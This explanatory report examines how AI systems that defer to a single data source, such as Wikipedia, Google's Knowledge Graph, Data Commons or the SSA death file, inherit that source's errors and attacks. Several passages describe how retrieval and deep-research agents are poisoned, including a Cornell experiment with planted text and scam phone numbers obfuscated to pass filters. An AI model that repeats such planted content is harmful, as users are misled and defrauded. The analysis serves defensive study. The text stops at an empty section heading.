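# Single authoritative data sources for AI systems as points of failure and attack

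## What it means for an AI system to rely on one source

AI systems take many of their facts from outside sources such as encyclopedias, government databases, standard training datasets and software registries. For a given kind of fact, designers often choose one source and have the system accept its content as correct without checking it against another. Such a source is *authoritative* in the sense used here. Relying on one source keeps answers consistent and lets an editor correct a mistake in one place, but it also makes the source a *single point of failure*, a part whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. One wrong entry, one attack or one decision by the people in charge of the source can then affect every system that reads from it.

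A Google search for Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, shows a card with his name, a photograph and a short description from Wikipedia. Volunteers write the Wikipedia article, and Google's automated systems collect material from it for the card. On August 12, 2026, the card also listed that day as Altman's date of death, although he was alive. McNeal (2026), in *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead*, traced the error to what appears to have been a vandal's edit to the Wikipedia article. No major news outlet had reported a death, so even a crude comparison with the news would have raised a doubt. Google said the date no longer appeared after users pointed it out.

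In this case, Wikipedia was *upstream*, meaning that the data came from it. Google's card was *downstream*, as is every other system that copies or reads the article. A *curator* is the person or body that decides what to add, change or remove in a source. On Wikipedia, volunteer editors do this. *Deference* means taking a source's answer over the model's own knowledge and over other sources.

Public bodies tend to define authority by legal or social standing. LetzData's *Authentic source* summarizes EU law as counting a source as authentic if it is the primary source of the information or if law or administrative practice recognizes it as authentic. Ordnance Survey's *What is authoritative data?* gives one definition based on legal authorization and another based on the trust of a community of users. Wikipedia has no legal mandate, but a system that copies a date of death from it without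 checking the date gives it the same power as an official register.

### Where the deference happens

An AI system can begin to rely on a source during training, before anyone uses the system. Training adjusts a language model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to predict the text in a dataset. The model retains many facts from that text, and researchers call this parametric knowledge. If the developers accept a standard dataset as it is, the model also learns the dataset's errors, and correcting the dataset later does not change the model until the developers retrain it.

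Retrieval gets around that delay. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), software fetches documents that match a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide the process into six stages. For the question about a public figure they run roughly as follows:

1. Someone maintains an outside source, for instance a collection of encyclopedia articles.
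2. Software cuts the articles into short passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It stores these in an index.
3. When a user asks whether the person is alive, the software searches the index for the passages closest to the question and ranks them.
4. It places the best passages in the model's prompt, next to the question.
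5. The model writes an answer from the prompt.
6. The system delivers the answer, often with a link to the passages behind it.

In this basic design, the search at stage 3 selects passages by how closely they match the question. A false passage about a person's death matches as well as a true one, so whether the error reaches the user depends largely on what the model does at stage 5.

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, put false statements about familiar things into the prompts of four open models and varied how authoritative the statements sounded. Qwen2.5-7B followed the false claim 90 percent of the time when the prompt stated it flatly, with wording such as "The grass is definitely purple," and 14 percent of the time when the prompt presented it as an unverified rumor. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" moved the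 result by only about one percentage point. The models tested are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the exact rates may not carry over to the strongest systems. *DenialRAG* (2026), a study of attacks on retrieval, notes that newer models may check retrieved claims against their own knowledge more often.

A model can check a source only against what it already knows. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models rely on memory for well-known facts and defer to outside text when their internal confidence is low. A death reported this morning is hard for any model to check because it happened after training ended. The report may seem unlikely given the model's training data, but that data contains nothing about the day's events that could contradict it. Designers want models to defer to outside text because a model that always preferred its memory would keep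 describing dead people as living.

A *live lookup* requests a specific value from a database or tool instead of searching through documents. Many such lookups go to a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as links between entities, such as a person linked to a date by the relation "date of death". Google says its Knowledge Graph holds billions of facts from public sources, licensed data such as sports scores and stock prices, and people and organizations that supply information about themselves. A lookup usually returns less context than a passage of text, so an AI assistant that receives only a date has no surrounding sentences to help it notice an error.

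Finally, an AI agent that writes or runs software may fetch components from a *registry*, an official index that maps names to items. The agent requests a package by name and assumes the code it receives is correct. A bad entry can do more than make the agent write something false, because the agent may run the code.

### Why designers want one source

The British government once tried to build such sources. Government Digital Service's *The characteristics of a register* (2015) proposed that each register be the only authoritative list of one type of thing, such as companies or countries, and that other registers link to it instead of copying it. The main attraction was consistency, because two public services will treat the same applicant differently if one department's list has a country that another's lacks. For the same reason, Government Digital Service's *Getting from data to registers*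 (2016) ruled out a "nation" register alongside the existing country register, unless it described a different concept.

Each register also had a custodian, a named person responsible for keeping it up to date, and the design called for a clear process for users to challenge an entry. The European Commission's *Updated Guidelines on Access to Base Registries* likewise make one organization accountable for collecting, using, updating and preserving the data. Registers were also meant to save work. The Government Digital Service's *Introducing registers* (2016) promised that publishers would update one list instead of several, and that service teams could concentrate on building the service instead of checking whether the data was still accurate.

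Besides being convenient, a shared source can save money. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays federal pensions and disability benefits, keeps a national file of reported deaths, the Death Master File. Under a pilot program, the Treasury's payment-checking system gained access to the full file, including state records it had previously lacked. GAO's *Social Security Death Data* (2026) reports that, according to the Treasury, the system helped to identify and to prevent or recover $113.5 million in improper payments in 2024, the pilot's first year.

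Designers who rely on one source give up a second source to check it against. A service team that no longer checks its data will not notice when the data goes wrong, and it has let the curator decide what counts as correct. Correcting the source also fixes an error everywhere only if every copy is updated to match. The Wikipedia essay *You can't fix Google through Wikipedia* warns that editing an article may not change Google's knowledge panel. A copy can also be wrong when the source is right. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: You're Really Dead, Really* described how Google's Knowledge Graph listed the living writer Amy Wilentz as dead because it had misread a mention of her father's death on her Wikipedia page.

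### Five ways a source can fail

Death records provide examples of every way a source can fail. By law, the Social Security Administration shares the Death Master File with other federal agencies and outside bodies, which use it to match records and prevent fraud. A false entry can therefore do a lot of damage. American Banker's *Changes to Social Security death list will affect banks* mentions closed accounts, foreclosures and loss of credit. An AI system that looked up a death in the file would inherit its faults.

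*Honest error* is a mistake made without intent to mislead. The Social Security Administration (SSA) posted about 5.6 million death records in 2025 and later found 12,504 of them, or 0.22 percent, to be erroneous, according to the SSA Office of Inspector General's *Audit Finds Social Security Administration’s Employees Did Not Always Document Reasons* (2026). Some errors began when a technician typed the wrong Social Security number, others when a relative, a bank or another agency sent an incorrect report. The rate is low, but it counts only the errors that SSA has found. SSA itself relies on reports from others, and a 2008 audit quoted by SSA (2025) found that the agency treated reports from funeral homes and friends or relatives as verified and posted them at once. Better security would not prevent these errors, because the people who submitted or entered the data were authorized to do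 so. Checking each report against a second one would help. Learning from past mistakes would also help, but the 2026 audit found that in 45 percent of the corrections sampled, staff had not documented why SSA recorded the death or why it later removed the record.

*Poisoning* means placing false or harmful content in a source through channels open to contributors. The vandal who edited Altman's article, for example, needed no stolen password because anyone could edit the page. A site can prevent some poisoning by restricting who edits prominent articles or holding changes for review, but this reduces the openness that keeps the site current. Researchers have also tested poisoning against RAG systems, where a handful of planted passages can be enough to change an answer.

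*Compromise* means gaining the curator's own powers, for example by stealing a key or an account. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Kentucky, in January 2023 a Kentucky man, Jesse Kipf, entered Hawaii's death registry with the username and password of a physician in another state. He certified his own death, in part to avoid child support payments, and many government databases then listed him as dead. He received an 81-month sentence for computer fraud and identity theft. Better security addresses compromise more directly than other failures. Requiring more than a password to log in would have made the stolen credentials harder to use.

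A *curator-directed change* is one made by someone with the authority to make it, whether or not it makes the source more accurate. In April 2025 SSA added 6,231 living immigrants to its death records at the direction of its acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, according to a letter from the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025). *Social Security is classifying more than 6,000 living immigrants as dead* (Weissert and Hussein, 2025) reported that the aim was to get them to leave the country. SSA reversed the entries in early June. Security controls keep out people who lack authority, so they do not protect against an instruction from the head of the agency. A public record of changes could have exposed the additions sooner, but not prevented them.

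*Withdrawal*, which can be partial, means that a source becomes unavailable or its curator stops updating it. The notice *Change in Public Death Master File Records* told users that from November 2011 the public version of the file would no longer include protected state records, removing about 4.2 million of its 89 million entries. A program that took a person's absence from the file as a sign that they were alive would immediately have become less reliable, even if every remaining entry was correct. Backups and spare servers protect against outages and attacks that take a source offline, but they can't make a curator keep publishing. In this case, the curator was applying a legal limit on disclosure.

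### Authentic, accurate and available

When people call a source "trusted," they often mean one of three things: that the data really came from the source (authenticity), that the data is correct (accuracy), or that the source will remain accessible (availability).

A digital signature can show that data is authentic, but not that it is accurate. The holder of a secret key uses it to compute a short code from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits. A match shows that the data has not changed since someone with the secret key signed it. If SSA had signed its death file in April 2025, the signature would have been valid even though the file included 6,231 living people. Even authenticity depends on who can use the key. In the Kipf case, prosecutors said in a release quoted in KTVZ's *Man who faked own death by hacking into death registry* that Kipf certified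 the death "using the digital signature of the doctor".

The British registers show that a data source can be designed for verification and still be shut down. Their design gave every entry a digital fingerprint and called for a history of changes that outsiders could verify. It also described registers as long-lived, since services and other registers would depend on them. Five years after the 2016 launch, Government Digital Service's *New guidance for publishing data* (2021) announced the closure of the service, which then held 51 datasets, and returned the publication of reference data to individual government organizations. The service had never left its trial stage. The National Archives kept the historical registers, but archived copies are not updated, so the list of countries, for example, does not reflect later changes.

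The CIA ended its World Factbook, a free reference on the world's countries, on February 4, 2026. Its farewell notice, *Spotlighting The World Factbook as We Bid a Fond Farewell* (CIA, 2026), gave no reason. Kaur (2026) reports in *CIA terminates World Factbook, overthrowing reference regime* that CNN's research desk had recently dropped subscriptions to other databases because the Factbook offered similar information. The head of the desk considered Britannica's country data as a replacement, but Britannica used the Factbook as one of its sources.

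## Data Commons and the case for one curated source

Google's Data Commons gives AI systems a single place to look up public statistics. It combines figures from the United Nations, national census bureaus, health ministries and hundreds of other sources into one free knowledge graph. An AI system can query it for the number of people over 65 in a county and get a figure with the name of its source, instead of having to choose among web pages that almost anyone could have written.

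The strongest case for a single curated source draws on two bodies of evidence. In 2024 Google tested how much access to Data Commons improved the accuracy of language models. In 2026 pranksters, scammers and academic researchers showed how easily outsiders could mislead AI systems that read the open web. This evidence does not clearly favor a single source, because a system could also avoid planted pages by using several vetted sources.

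### How Data Commons combines public statistics

Agencies publish statistics in many formats and often use different names for the same quantity. To combine them, Google's staff work out what each dataset measures and describe it in Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labeling data. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Data Commons graph held more than 250 billion data points. Coverage was best for the United States, with over 180,000 statistical variables at the national level. It was much lower for other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and lower still for the rest of the world.

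Data Commons also accepts questions in ordinary English. Software translates each question into the graph's vocabulary and retrieves the figure from the database, so the result can be the wrong figure but not a fabricated one.

Data Commons has advantages over a web search. Shared labels make it easier to tell whether figures for two countries measure the same thing. When an agency corrects a number, Google can import the correction once for every system that reads the graph. Strangers also can't add comments to a census table, as they can on many web pages.

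### DataGemma's two methods

DataGemma is a set of models that Google released in September 2024 to answer questions with the help of Data Commons. The models are versions of Gemma, Google's family of freely downloadable language models, and they use the graph in two ways.

In *retrieval interleaved generation* (RIG), the model writes a query beside each number it produces:

1. The model answers the user's question as usual, including any statistics it remembers.
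2. Next to each statistic, it writes a short question for Data Commons that names the quantity, the place and, where relevant, the date.
3. Other software picks out the quantity and the place, matches them to entries in the graph, and fits the question to one of a small set of templates, such as "How many XX in YY".
4. Data Commons returns a figure, usually a single number with a unit.
5. The user sees the model's number and the Data Commons figure together, with the source of the latter.

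To teach the models step 2, the researchers collected about 400 answers that contained statistics. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, inserted a question beside each number, and the researchers rewrote the bad questions by hand. They then trained two Gemma models on the results, with 7 billion and 27 billion parameters. This method shows both numbers, so the user can still decide which to believe.

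DataGemma's version of RAG fetches the data before any model writes an answer:

1. A Gemma model breaks the user's question into simpler ones, such as what a given quantity is in a given place.
2. Data Commons returns a table for each question it can answer.
3. Software puts the tables and the original question into a prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro.
4. Gemini writes the answer.

The prompts can be very long because comparing all 50 US states may require several tables covering many years. They averaged 38,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and the longest had 348,000. With this method the user sees only one set of numbers, so the system relies more fully on Data Commons.

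### What the 2024 tests found

The researchers wrote 101 test questions, 96 of them about statistics. The other five included a request for a haiku, to check that the extra training had not damaged the models' ordinary abilities. For RIG, evaluators compared the two numbers wherever Data Commons returned one:

| RIG result | 7-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Data Commons figure correct | 57.7% | 58.8% |
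| Model's own figure correct | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |
| Figures compared | 366 | 114 |

The Data Commons figures were far more accurate than the models' own, but the table probably overstates the gain over an ordinary model. Training on answers full of statistics seems to have made the models produce more numbers, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues suspected that it made the smaller model more likely to invent numbers.

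Most of the remaining errors came from writing the question or matching it to a statistic. In 21 to 27 percent of the comparisons, Data Commons returned a statistic that was related to the question but did not answer it, often because it lacked the right one. In another 7 percent, the model wrote a poor question. These errors can be hard for users to spot because the number may be genuine and carry the name of a respected agency.

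Data Commons left more than half of the models' questions unanswered, most often because it had no dataset on the subject. The researchers reported that it answered only 23 to 24 percent, but their own counts give 46 percent for the smaller model (366 figures from 793 questions) and 28 percent for the larger (114 from 407).

With RAG, about 99 percent of the numbers in the answers were accurate, compared with 39 percent when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered from memory. The evaluators checked the RAG numbers against the tables that Data Commons had returned, so the 99 percent measures how faithfully Gemini copied those tables. A number copied correctly from a wrong table would have counted as accurate. Gemini had no table to copy when it answered from memory, so the 39 percent presumably rests on a different check.

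Gemini was also less reliable when it drew conclusions from the tables, and roughly a quarter of its inferences were wrong or went beyond the data. It might leave a country out of a top five, or take a median age of 35 as evidence of many young professionals and families. Coverage was again low. Only 24 or 29 of the 101 answers included statistics from Data Commons, depending on which Gemma model had written the queries. On its own, Gemini offered statistics for 9 percent of the questions.

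People who knew nothing about the project still preferred the larger model's RIG answers to the untrained model's 76 percent of the time, which the researchers thought was partly because the answers included statistics. This preference is weak evidence of quality, because both numbers were wrong in more than a quarter of the comparisons.

These models are now more than two years old. A current model would probably write better queries and make fewer false inferences, but it still could not get a dataset from Data Commons that the graph does not contain.

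### A server for AI agents

In September 2025 Google made the graph available to AI agents in general by releasing a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Shah (2025), in *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, presented the server as a way to reduce invented figures without developers having to learn the database's interface. Its first user was the ONE Campaign, which advocates for investment in Africa. The campaign built an agent that searches tens of millions of data points on health financing, for example to find the countries most exposed to cuts in aid.

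At first, developers had to run the server on their own machines. In February 2026, Google began hosting it as a free service (Moscoe, 2026, *Access public data insights faster*). Google's Data Commons extension for its command-line AI tool switched to the hosted server automatically. Hosting saves developers work and lets Google update the software for everyone at once, but an outage or a faulty update at Google could also affect every agent that uses the hosted server at the same time.

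### Many agencies behind one graph

Google compiles Data Commons from figures that other organizations collect, such as unemployment rates and death counts. Its sources include the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the World Health Organization and national census bureaus. The project's 2023 paper, *Data Commons*, also lists partners outside government, including Harvard, Stanford and Feeding America, a network of US food banks.

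One of DataGemma's sample answers shows how long the chain can be. Asked whether the world was using more renewable energy, the model replied that renewables supplied 18.71 percent of global energy consumption in 2021, up from 16.87 percent in 2000. The footnotes credit the Global SDG Database, in which the UN tracks progress toward its development goals, and direct the reader to Data Commons. International agencies supply the UN database's figures, drawing in turn on data from national governments. A mistake in a large country's energy accounts could pass through two or three respected institutions before it reached the model, and the footnote would name only one of them.

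Even with hundreds of sources, the graph may have nothing to contradict a wrong figure, because often only one agency measures a given quantity. Questions that combine subjects are more exposed to such errors. One of the researchers' examples is whether US states with a lot of coal-fired power also have high rates of chronic lung disease. Answering it takes both energy and health data, and the answer can be wrong if either dataset is. If each dataset were right 99 percent of the time and their errors were independent, both would be right about 98 percent of the time (0.99 × 0.99). Ten such datasets would all be right only about 90 percent of the time.

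Google adds another point of failure when it combines the data, because its staff may misread what a column in an agency's table measures. Google's curation also cannot prevent a government from altering or withdrawing the data it publishes.

### False answers planted on the open web

Systems that read the open web face a different danger, because people can add false material without working for a statistical agency or breaking into one. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group, openly invent stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. The group formed in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

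One of its stories was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies after infecting President Donald Trump, who had also died. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo gave AI-generated answers that presented Trump's death as fact. The technology site Futurism was the first to report the error. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, Dellinger (2026) blamed both the activists and the AI, which had made false connections between several sources. DuckDuckGo's AI tools run on other companies' models, including small ones such as Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.4 nano.

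The entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, describes an answer that gave June 7 as the date of death and cited ABC News and a news site called WKNA 49. According to a summary in the entry from the fact-checking site Mimikama, WKNA 49 had picked up the Reddit story and published it as a real report. A reader who found the claim on both Reddit and WKNA 49 might have taken that as confirmation, although WKNA 49 had only repeated the Reddit story. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* notes that DuckDuckGo's tool later stopped presenting the story as true.

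In the Dark Sourcery campaign, scammers seeking profit planted false customer-service numbers where search engines and chatbots would find them. People who asked how to cancel a flight could reach a professional-sounding call center that charged far more than the official fees. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz detected active attacks on 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. The scammers wrote the numbers with emojis and unusual characters to get past filters, and AI systems could still read them.

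Thousands of new posts appeared each day, many of them on government and university websites. Deleting a post did not always help, because AI systems could still find archived copies. When the researchers reported the problem, Google replied that misleading AI answers fell outside its program for rewarding reports of security flaws. OpenAI closed the report because it could not reproduce the results. Most of the affected brands that responded saw no breach of their own systems and so nothing to fix.

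The security company Aurascape had described a similar scheme in December 2025. The scammers poisoned YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews with false airline phone numbers, and they uploaded files to compromised government and university sites. They wrote the text as questions and answers so that a model could easily quote it.

Fake shops have reached chatbot users as well. The company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Landymore (2026) reported in November, in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, that risky sites appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57 percent recommended it and only 9 percent warned the shopper away.

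### The Cornell experiment

A *deep-research agent* turns one question into many web searches and writes a report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that running many searches often does not dilute the effect of a single bad page, because different searches on a topic keep returning the same few pages.

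The three Cornell Tech researchers gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, especially Reddit. One YouTube video turned up for all 11 questions in a set of product comparisons. An attacker could therefore choose a page worth poisoning without knowing exactly what a user would ask.

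The researchers intercepted the agents' search results instead of changing live web pages, to avoid misleading real people. Whenever a chosen page came up, they added about 13 words to its excerpt. In one test, the added words praised Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant near Austin that does not exist. Co-STORM's report then recommended the restaurant and cited the Reddit thread.

The attack has to clear two hurdles. The altered page must reach the agent, and the agent must then name the invented product or business in its report:

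P(named) = P(page reaches agent) × P(named, if page reaches agent)

For Co-STORM, with one altered page per topic, this came to 0.606 × 0.506, or about 31 percent of reports. The figure was 22 percent for OmniThink and 37 percent for STORM. The attack depended as much on the choice of page as on the short text, since the agents never named the invented item unless an altered page had reached them. News coverage, such as 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, concentrated on how short the text was.

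Longer pages gave only modest protection. When the agents read whole Reddit threads, the planted text came at the end and made up less than 4 percent of what they retrieved, but they still named the invented item in 30 to 53 percent of the runs in which the text reached them. Results also varied by subject. STORM recommended an invented alternative to the roadside-assistance club AAA whenever the planted text reached it, but it never recommended an invented cryptocurrency investment.

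All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so current systems may be harder to fool. The experiment also assumed that the planted text would stay online long enough for a search engine to index it, but moderators might delete it first. The researchers could not attack commercial agents without posting false material on the live web, so they could only count citations. User-written pages made up 12.1 percent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 percent of those from OpenAI's Deep Research.

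People were already trying similar attacks on Reddit. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a forum on biohacking, the practice of experimenting on one's own body, accused sellers of peptides and hormone therapies of covertly posting there to influence chatbots. Zhang and colleagues then simulated such an attack with 460 questions about supplements, and Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10 percent of its reports. A Reddit spokesperson responded that the company had fought spam and manipulation for two decades and had begun asking suspicious automated accounts to verify themselves, according to Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams*.

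### One source or several vetted ones

These cases are good evidence that a page shouldn't be believed just because it matches a question, but they are weaker evidence for relying on one source. A search tool limited to ten established news organizations, rather than one, would still have had no report of Trump's death to repeat.

However, adding sources without vetting them does little good. WKNA 49 added a second page to the rabies story but no independent evidence. The scammers spread the same phone numbers across many sites, and Lasker pointed out that people trust a number more when several sources seem to confirm it. One well-maintained source is safer against this kind of attack than many pages that anyone can edit.

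The phone number case also shows how specific the vetting has to be. The best source for a company's number, whether Lufthansa's or a bank's, is the company itself. A system that looked up each number on the company's own site would use one source per fact but hundreds of sources in all. Trusting every government or university website would have let some of the false numbers through, because scammers had posted on those sites.

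The Cornell researchers tested a crude form of vetting. They blocked eight sites with user-written content, including Reddit and Wikipedia, and ran Co-STORM again. The agent still found about 10 pages per question, down from 12.5, and an automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still consider blocking harmful to quality, because the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and would barely change if first-hand advice were lost. That loss matters less for questions about weight-loss supplements, where hardly any user-written pages recurred in the searches, perhaps because health authorities' websites dominate the results. It matters more for questions that statistical agencies don't cover, such as where to have brunch in Austin or how to cancel a cable contract.

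Beyond vetting, a single graph mostly adds consistency. Two careful agencies can both be right and still publish different unemployment rates because they define unemployment differently. A model that compared two countries using one rate from each agency could report a gap that did not exist. Shared labels help prevent this, but they don't help if the agency's number is wrong. Neither Google nor the Cornell team has compared the two designs directly. Google measured accuracy when nobody was attacking Data Commons, and the Cornell team attacked agents that had no curated database to consult.

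Google's *Announcing the Data Commons Gemini CLI extension* suggests comparing figures from Data Commons with the results of a Google search, so Google itself does not insist on a single source. The comparison could expose a badly matched statistic, but it would be less useful against an error by the agency, since many web pages giving the figure will have copied it from the same source.

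## Google's Knowledge Graph and the false report of Sam Altman's death

Unlike Data Commons, which takes its figures from statistical agencies, Google's Knowledge Graph takes some of its facts from Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit. The Knowledge Graph is the database behind many of the facts in Google's search results. On August 12, 2026, Google's *knowledge panel* for Sam Altman, the box of facts shown beside or above the search results for a well-known person, place or organization, gave a false date of death. Wikipedia's volunteers removed the false report after 42 minutes, but about two hours later someone posted a screenshot of Google's panel with the date of death still in it.

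### The timeline of August 12

Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so most of the day's events have exact times. The first four times below come from tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died*. The last comes from the ID number of Google's post on X, which encodes the time it was posted.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:47 | An editor rewrites Altman's Wikipedia biography in the past tense, claiming that he was assassinated in Seattle that day |
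| 10:29 | A volunteer reverses the edit |
| 12:36 | A user posts a screenshot of Google's panel showing the date of death |
| 12:39 | A second account puts the date back on Wikipedia, and volunteers remove it within minutes |
| About 16:06 | Google says on X that the date no longer appears |

The 12:39 edit cannot explain the screenshot, which was already online. Google's software most likely copied the article between 09:47 and 10:29 and did not pick up the correction for at least two hours. This inference is uncertain, partly because the user may have taken the screenshot well before posting it. Kolbe, Bri and colleagues (2026) also report in *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life* that several temporary accounts briefly restored the claim shortly after the first removal. Google may have copied the date from one of those edits if any came before 12:36, although tbreak's report mentions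 none that early.

The public record does not show when Google's software copied the false date, how many people saw it or when it disappeared. Google's post gives only an upper limit on how long it was displayed. If the date was gone by 16:06, the panel showed it for at most about 6 hours and 20 minutes, and for at most 5 hours and 37 minutes after the first correction on Wikipedia. Google said in the post that the error "was not a manual change by Google" and that vandalism of public sources can affect search results. The post did not explain the delay.

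The panel also contradicted itself, showing a date of death while its overview still described Altman as the current "CEO of OpenAI". The vandal had put the biography into the past tense, so Google had probably filled the two parts of the panel at different times or from different sources. Software could have caught the contradiction from the panel alone. The blog onyxdigital, in *The correction runs on a different clock*, proposes that a search engine should refuse to show a death next to a current job. That rule would sometimes hold back a true report, because a job title may also take time to update after someone dies.

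### How Google fills a panel

Google launched the Knowledge Graph in 2012, and by 2020 it held more than 500 billion facts on five billion people, places and things. Google says the facts come from hundreds of sources and calls Wikipedia "a commonly-cited source". Google also works with medical providers on health topics, and website owners can add special code to their pages to announce things like upcoming events. According to Google's *About knowledge panels*, the subject of a panel can also claim it and suggest changes.

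Software assembles the panels automatically and updates them "as information changes on the web". Google does not say how often the updates happen or how the software handles disagreements between sources. Using hundreds of sources therefore doesn't mean that several support each fact. In Altman's case, a single edit to one article was apparently enough to change whether the panel showed him as alive.

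Anyone can also report an error in a panel through a feedback link. According to Google's *How we keep Search relevant and useful*, staff may check a fact and update it by hand if the automatic systems have not already fixed it. Google also has tools for sending corrections to sources such as Wikipedia. Reports from the public usually take longer to work than they did for Altman. Editors should expect to wait a few days, according to the Wikipedia essay on fixing Google's errors.

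Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, stores facts as separate entries instead of prose. A person's entry might have one field for the date of birth and another for the employer, so software can read it without interpreting sentences. Search engines and the voice assistants Alexa and Siri use Wikidata, according to *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), a study of vandalism on the site. Anyone can edit Wikidata too, which gives vandals a second way to reach the same systems. An AI model that retrieves facts from a knowledge graph like Wikidata is vulnerable in the same way, and researchers have attacked such systems directly.

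### Confusion with AI-written answers

Some reports blamed the wrong part of Google. The Hungarian site PCWPlus, in *A Google AI eltemette Sam Altmant, az OpenAI még élő vezérét*, said the false date had appeared in an AI Overview, the language-model summary at the top of many search results pages. *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO*, a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributed the error to Google's "AI-powered search and knowledge panel".

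According to tbreak, the date came from the Knowledge Graph, which is older than AI Overviews and works differently. The software behind a panel copies a value into a field, whereas a language model composes new text and can combine unrelated pages into a false story, as DuckDuckGo's tool did with the rabies hoax. In Altman's case, the software seems to have copied the value accurately, so a better language model would not have helped unless Google had also used it to check the date. onyxdigital found no evidence that any large language model repeated the false report of his death after Wikipedia's correction.

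The two kinds of system are becoming harder to tell apart. *CONFIRMED*, from the newsletter wikify, reports that Google has begun using AI to write the overview text in the panels of some actors, musicians and other celebrities. Such a panel can contain both copied facts and generated sentences.

### The California Republican Party and Siri

Google's panels had displayed Wikipedia vandalism before. On May 31, 2018, shortly before California's primary election, the panel for the California Republican Party listed "Nazism" among the party's ideologies. Fortune (2018) reported that the list disappeared that day, after Vice News asked Google about it. Kevin McCarthy, then the Republican House majority leader, had already cited the panel as evidence of bias against conservatives.

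Accounts differ on how long the word had been on Wikipedia. Poynter (2018) found an edit made at about 07:40 UTC that day, which another editor removed within a minute, and supposed that Google had copied the page before the removal. But *Google blames Wikipedia for linking California GOP to Nazism* (2018) reported two such edits in a week, the first of which stayed up for almost the whole week. Vice's *Google Started a Political Shitstorm Because of Its Over-Reliance on Wikipedia* dated the removal of this longer-lived edit to Wednesday, the day before the panel made news. That edit is the likelier source because Google's software had days to copy it rather than seconds.

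On either account, Google was displaying a word that Wikipedia had already removed. In Engadget's *Google search showed ‘Nazism’ as a California Republican Party ideology* (2018), a Google spokesperson said the panel would have corrected itself "once we processed the removal from Wikipedia". The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia and Wikidata, added that the vandalism had not been visible in the text of the article. Most human readers would never have seen what Google's software read, which may be why the vandalism lasted so long.

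That November, vandals kept replacing the photograph in Donald Trump's Wikipedia article with a picture of a penis, and Apple's voice assistant, Siri, showed it to people who asked who Trump was or how old he was. iMore's *Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia* quotes a Wikipedia administrator who said the fight over the photograph lasted about 2 hours and 5 minutes. Siri's picture switched back and forth during that time, apparently because Siri read Wikipedia almost live. Apple stopped the problem by sending such questions to a web search.

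A system that reads a source live exposes users to every act of vandalism, but it also shows them each correction immediately. A system that keeps its own copy will miss most short-lived vandalism, but it can keep showing any that it does copy after the source has been corrected. This seems to have happened with Google's panel in both 2018 and 2026. It can also happen with the copies of Wikipedia that developers use to train models, where an error may last much longer.

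### Google's figures for its filters

Google said in 2018 that it had systems to catch vandalism before it reached search results. Poynter quoted the company as saying that more than 99.9 percent of the Wikipedia edits shown in knowledge panels were not vandalism. Most of those edits would have been harmless even without a filter, so the figure doesn't show how much vandalism Google's systems caught.

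Wikimedia estimated at the time that about 2.5 percent of daily edits were vandalism. If the same share applied to the articles behind Google's panels, 25 of every 1,000 edits would be vandalism, and at least 24 of those would have to be stopped for the 99.9 percent figure to be right. Wikipedia's own volunteers and software would have stopped many of them, so the 99.9 percent figure doesn't show how much Google's systems contributed.

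Two years later, Google said in *Our latest investments in information quality in Search and News* that its systems now detected 99 percent of potential vandalism on Wikipedia, but it did not explain how it had measured this. Danny Sullivan, Google's spokesman on search, had said in March 2020 that there were protections but that he could not be specific, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

Even a filter that good would let some vandalism through. Poynter put the volume of editing at about 10 edits per second, or 864,000 a day. At Wikimedia's rate, about 21,600 of those would be vandalism, and a filter that missed 1 percent would pass 216 of them every day. Volunteers would remove many before Google copied them, and many would concern facts that no panel displays. But in December 2023, Google's panels listed two living rappers, Eminem and Bia, as having died on December 10. PhoneArena's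 *Last weekend Google spread the date that Eminem died* traced the Eminem report to Wikipedia, and Newsweek traced the Bia report to a troll's edit of her article.

### How common vandalism is and how long it lasts

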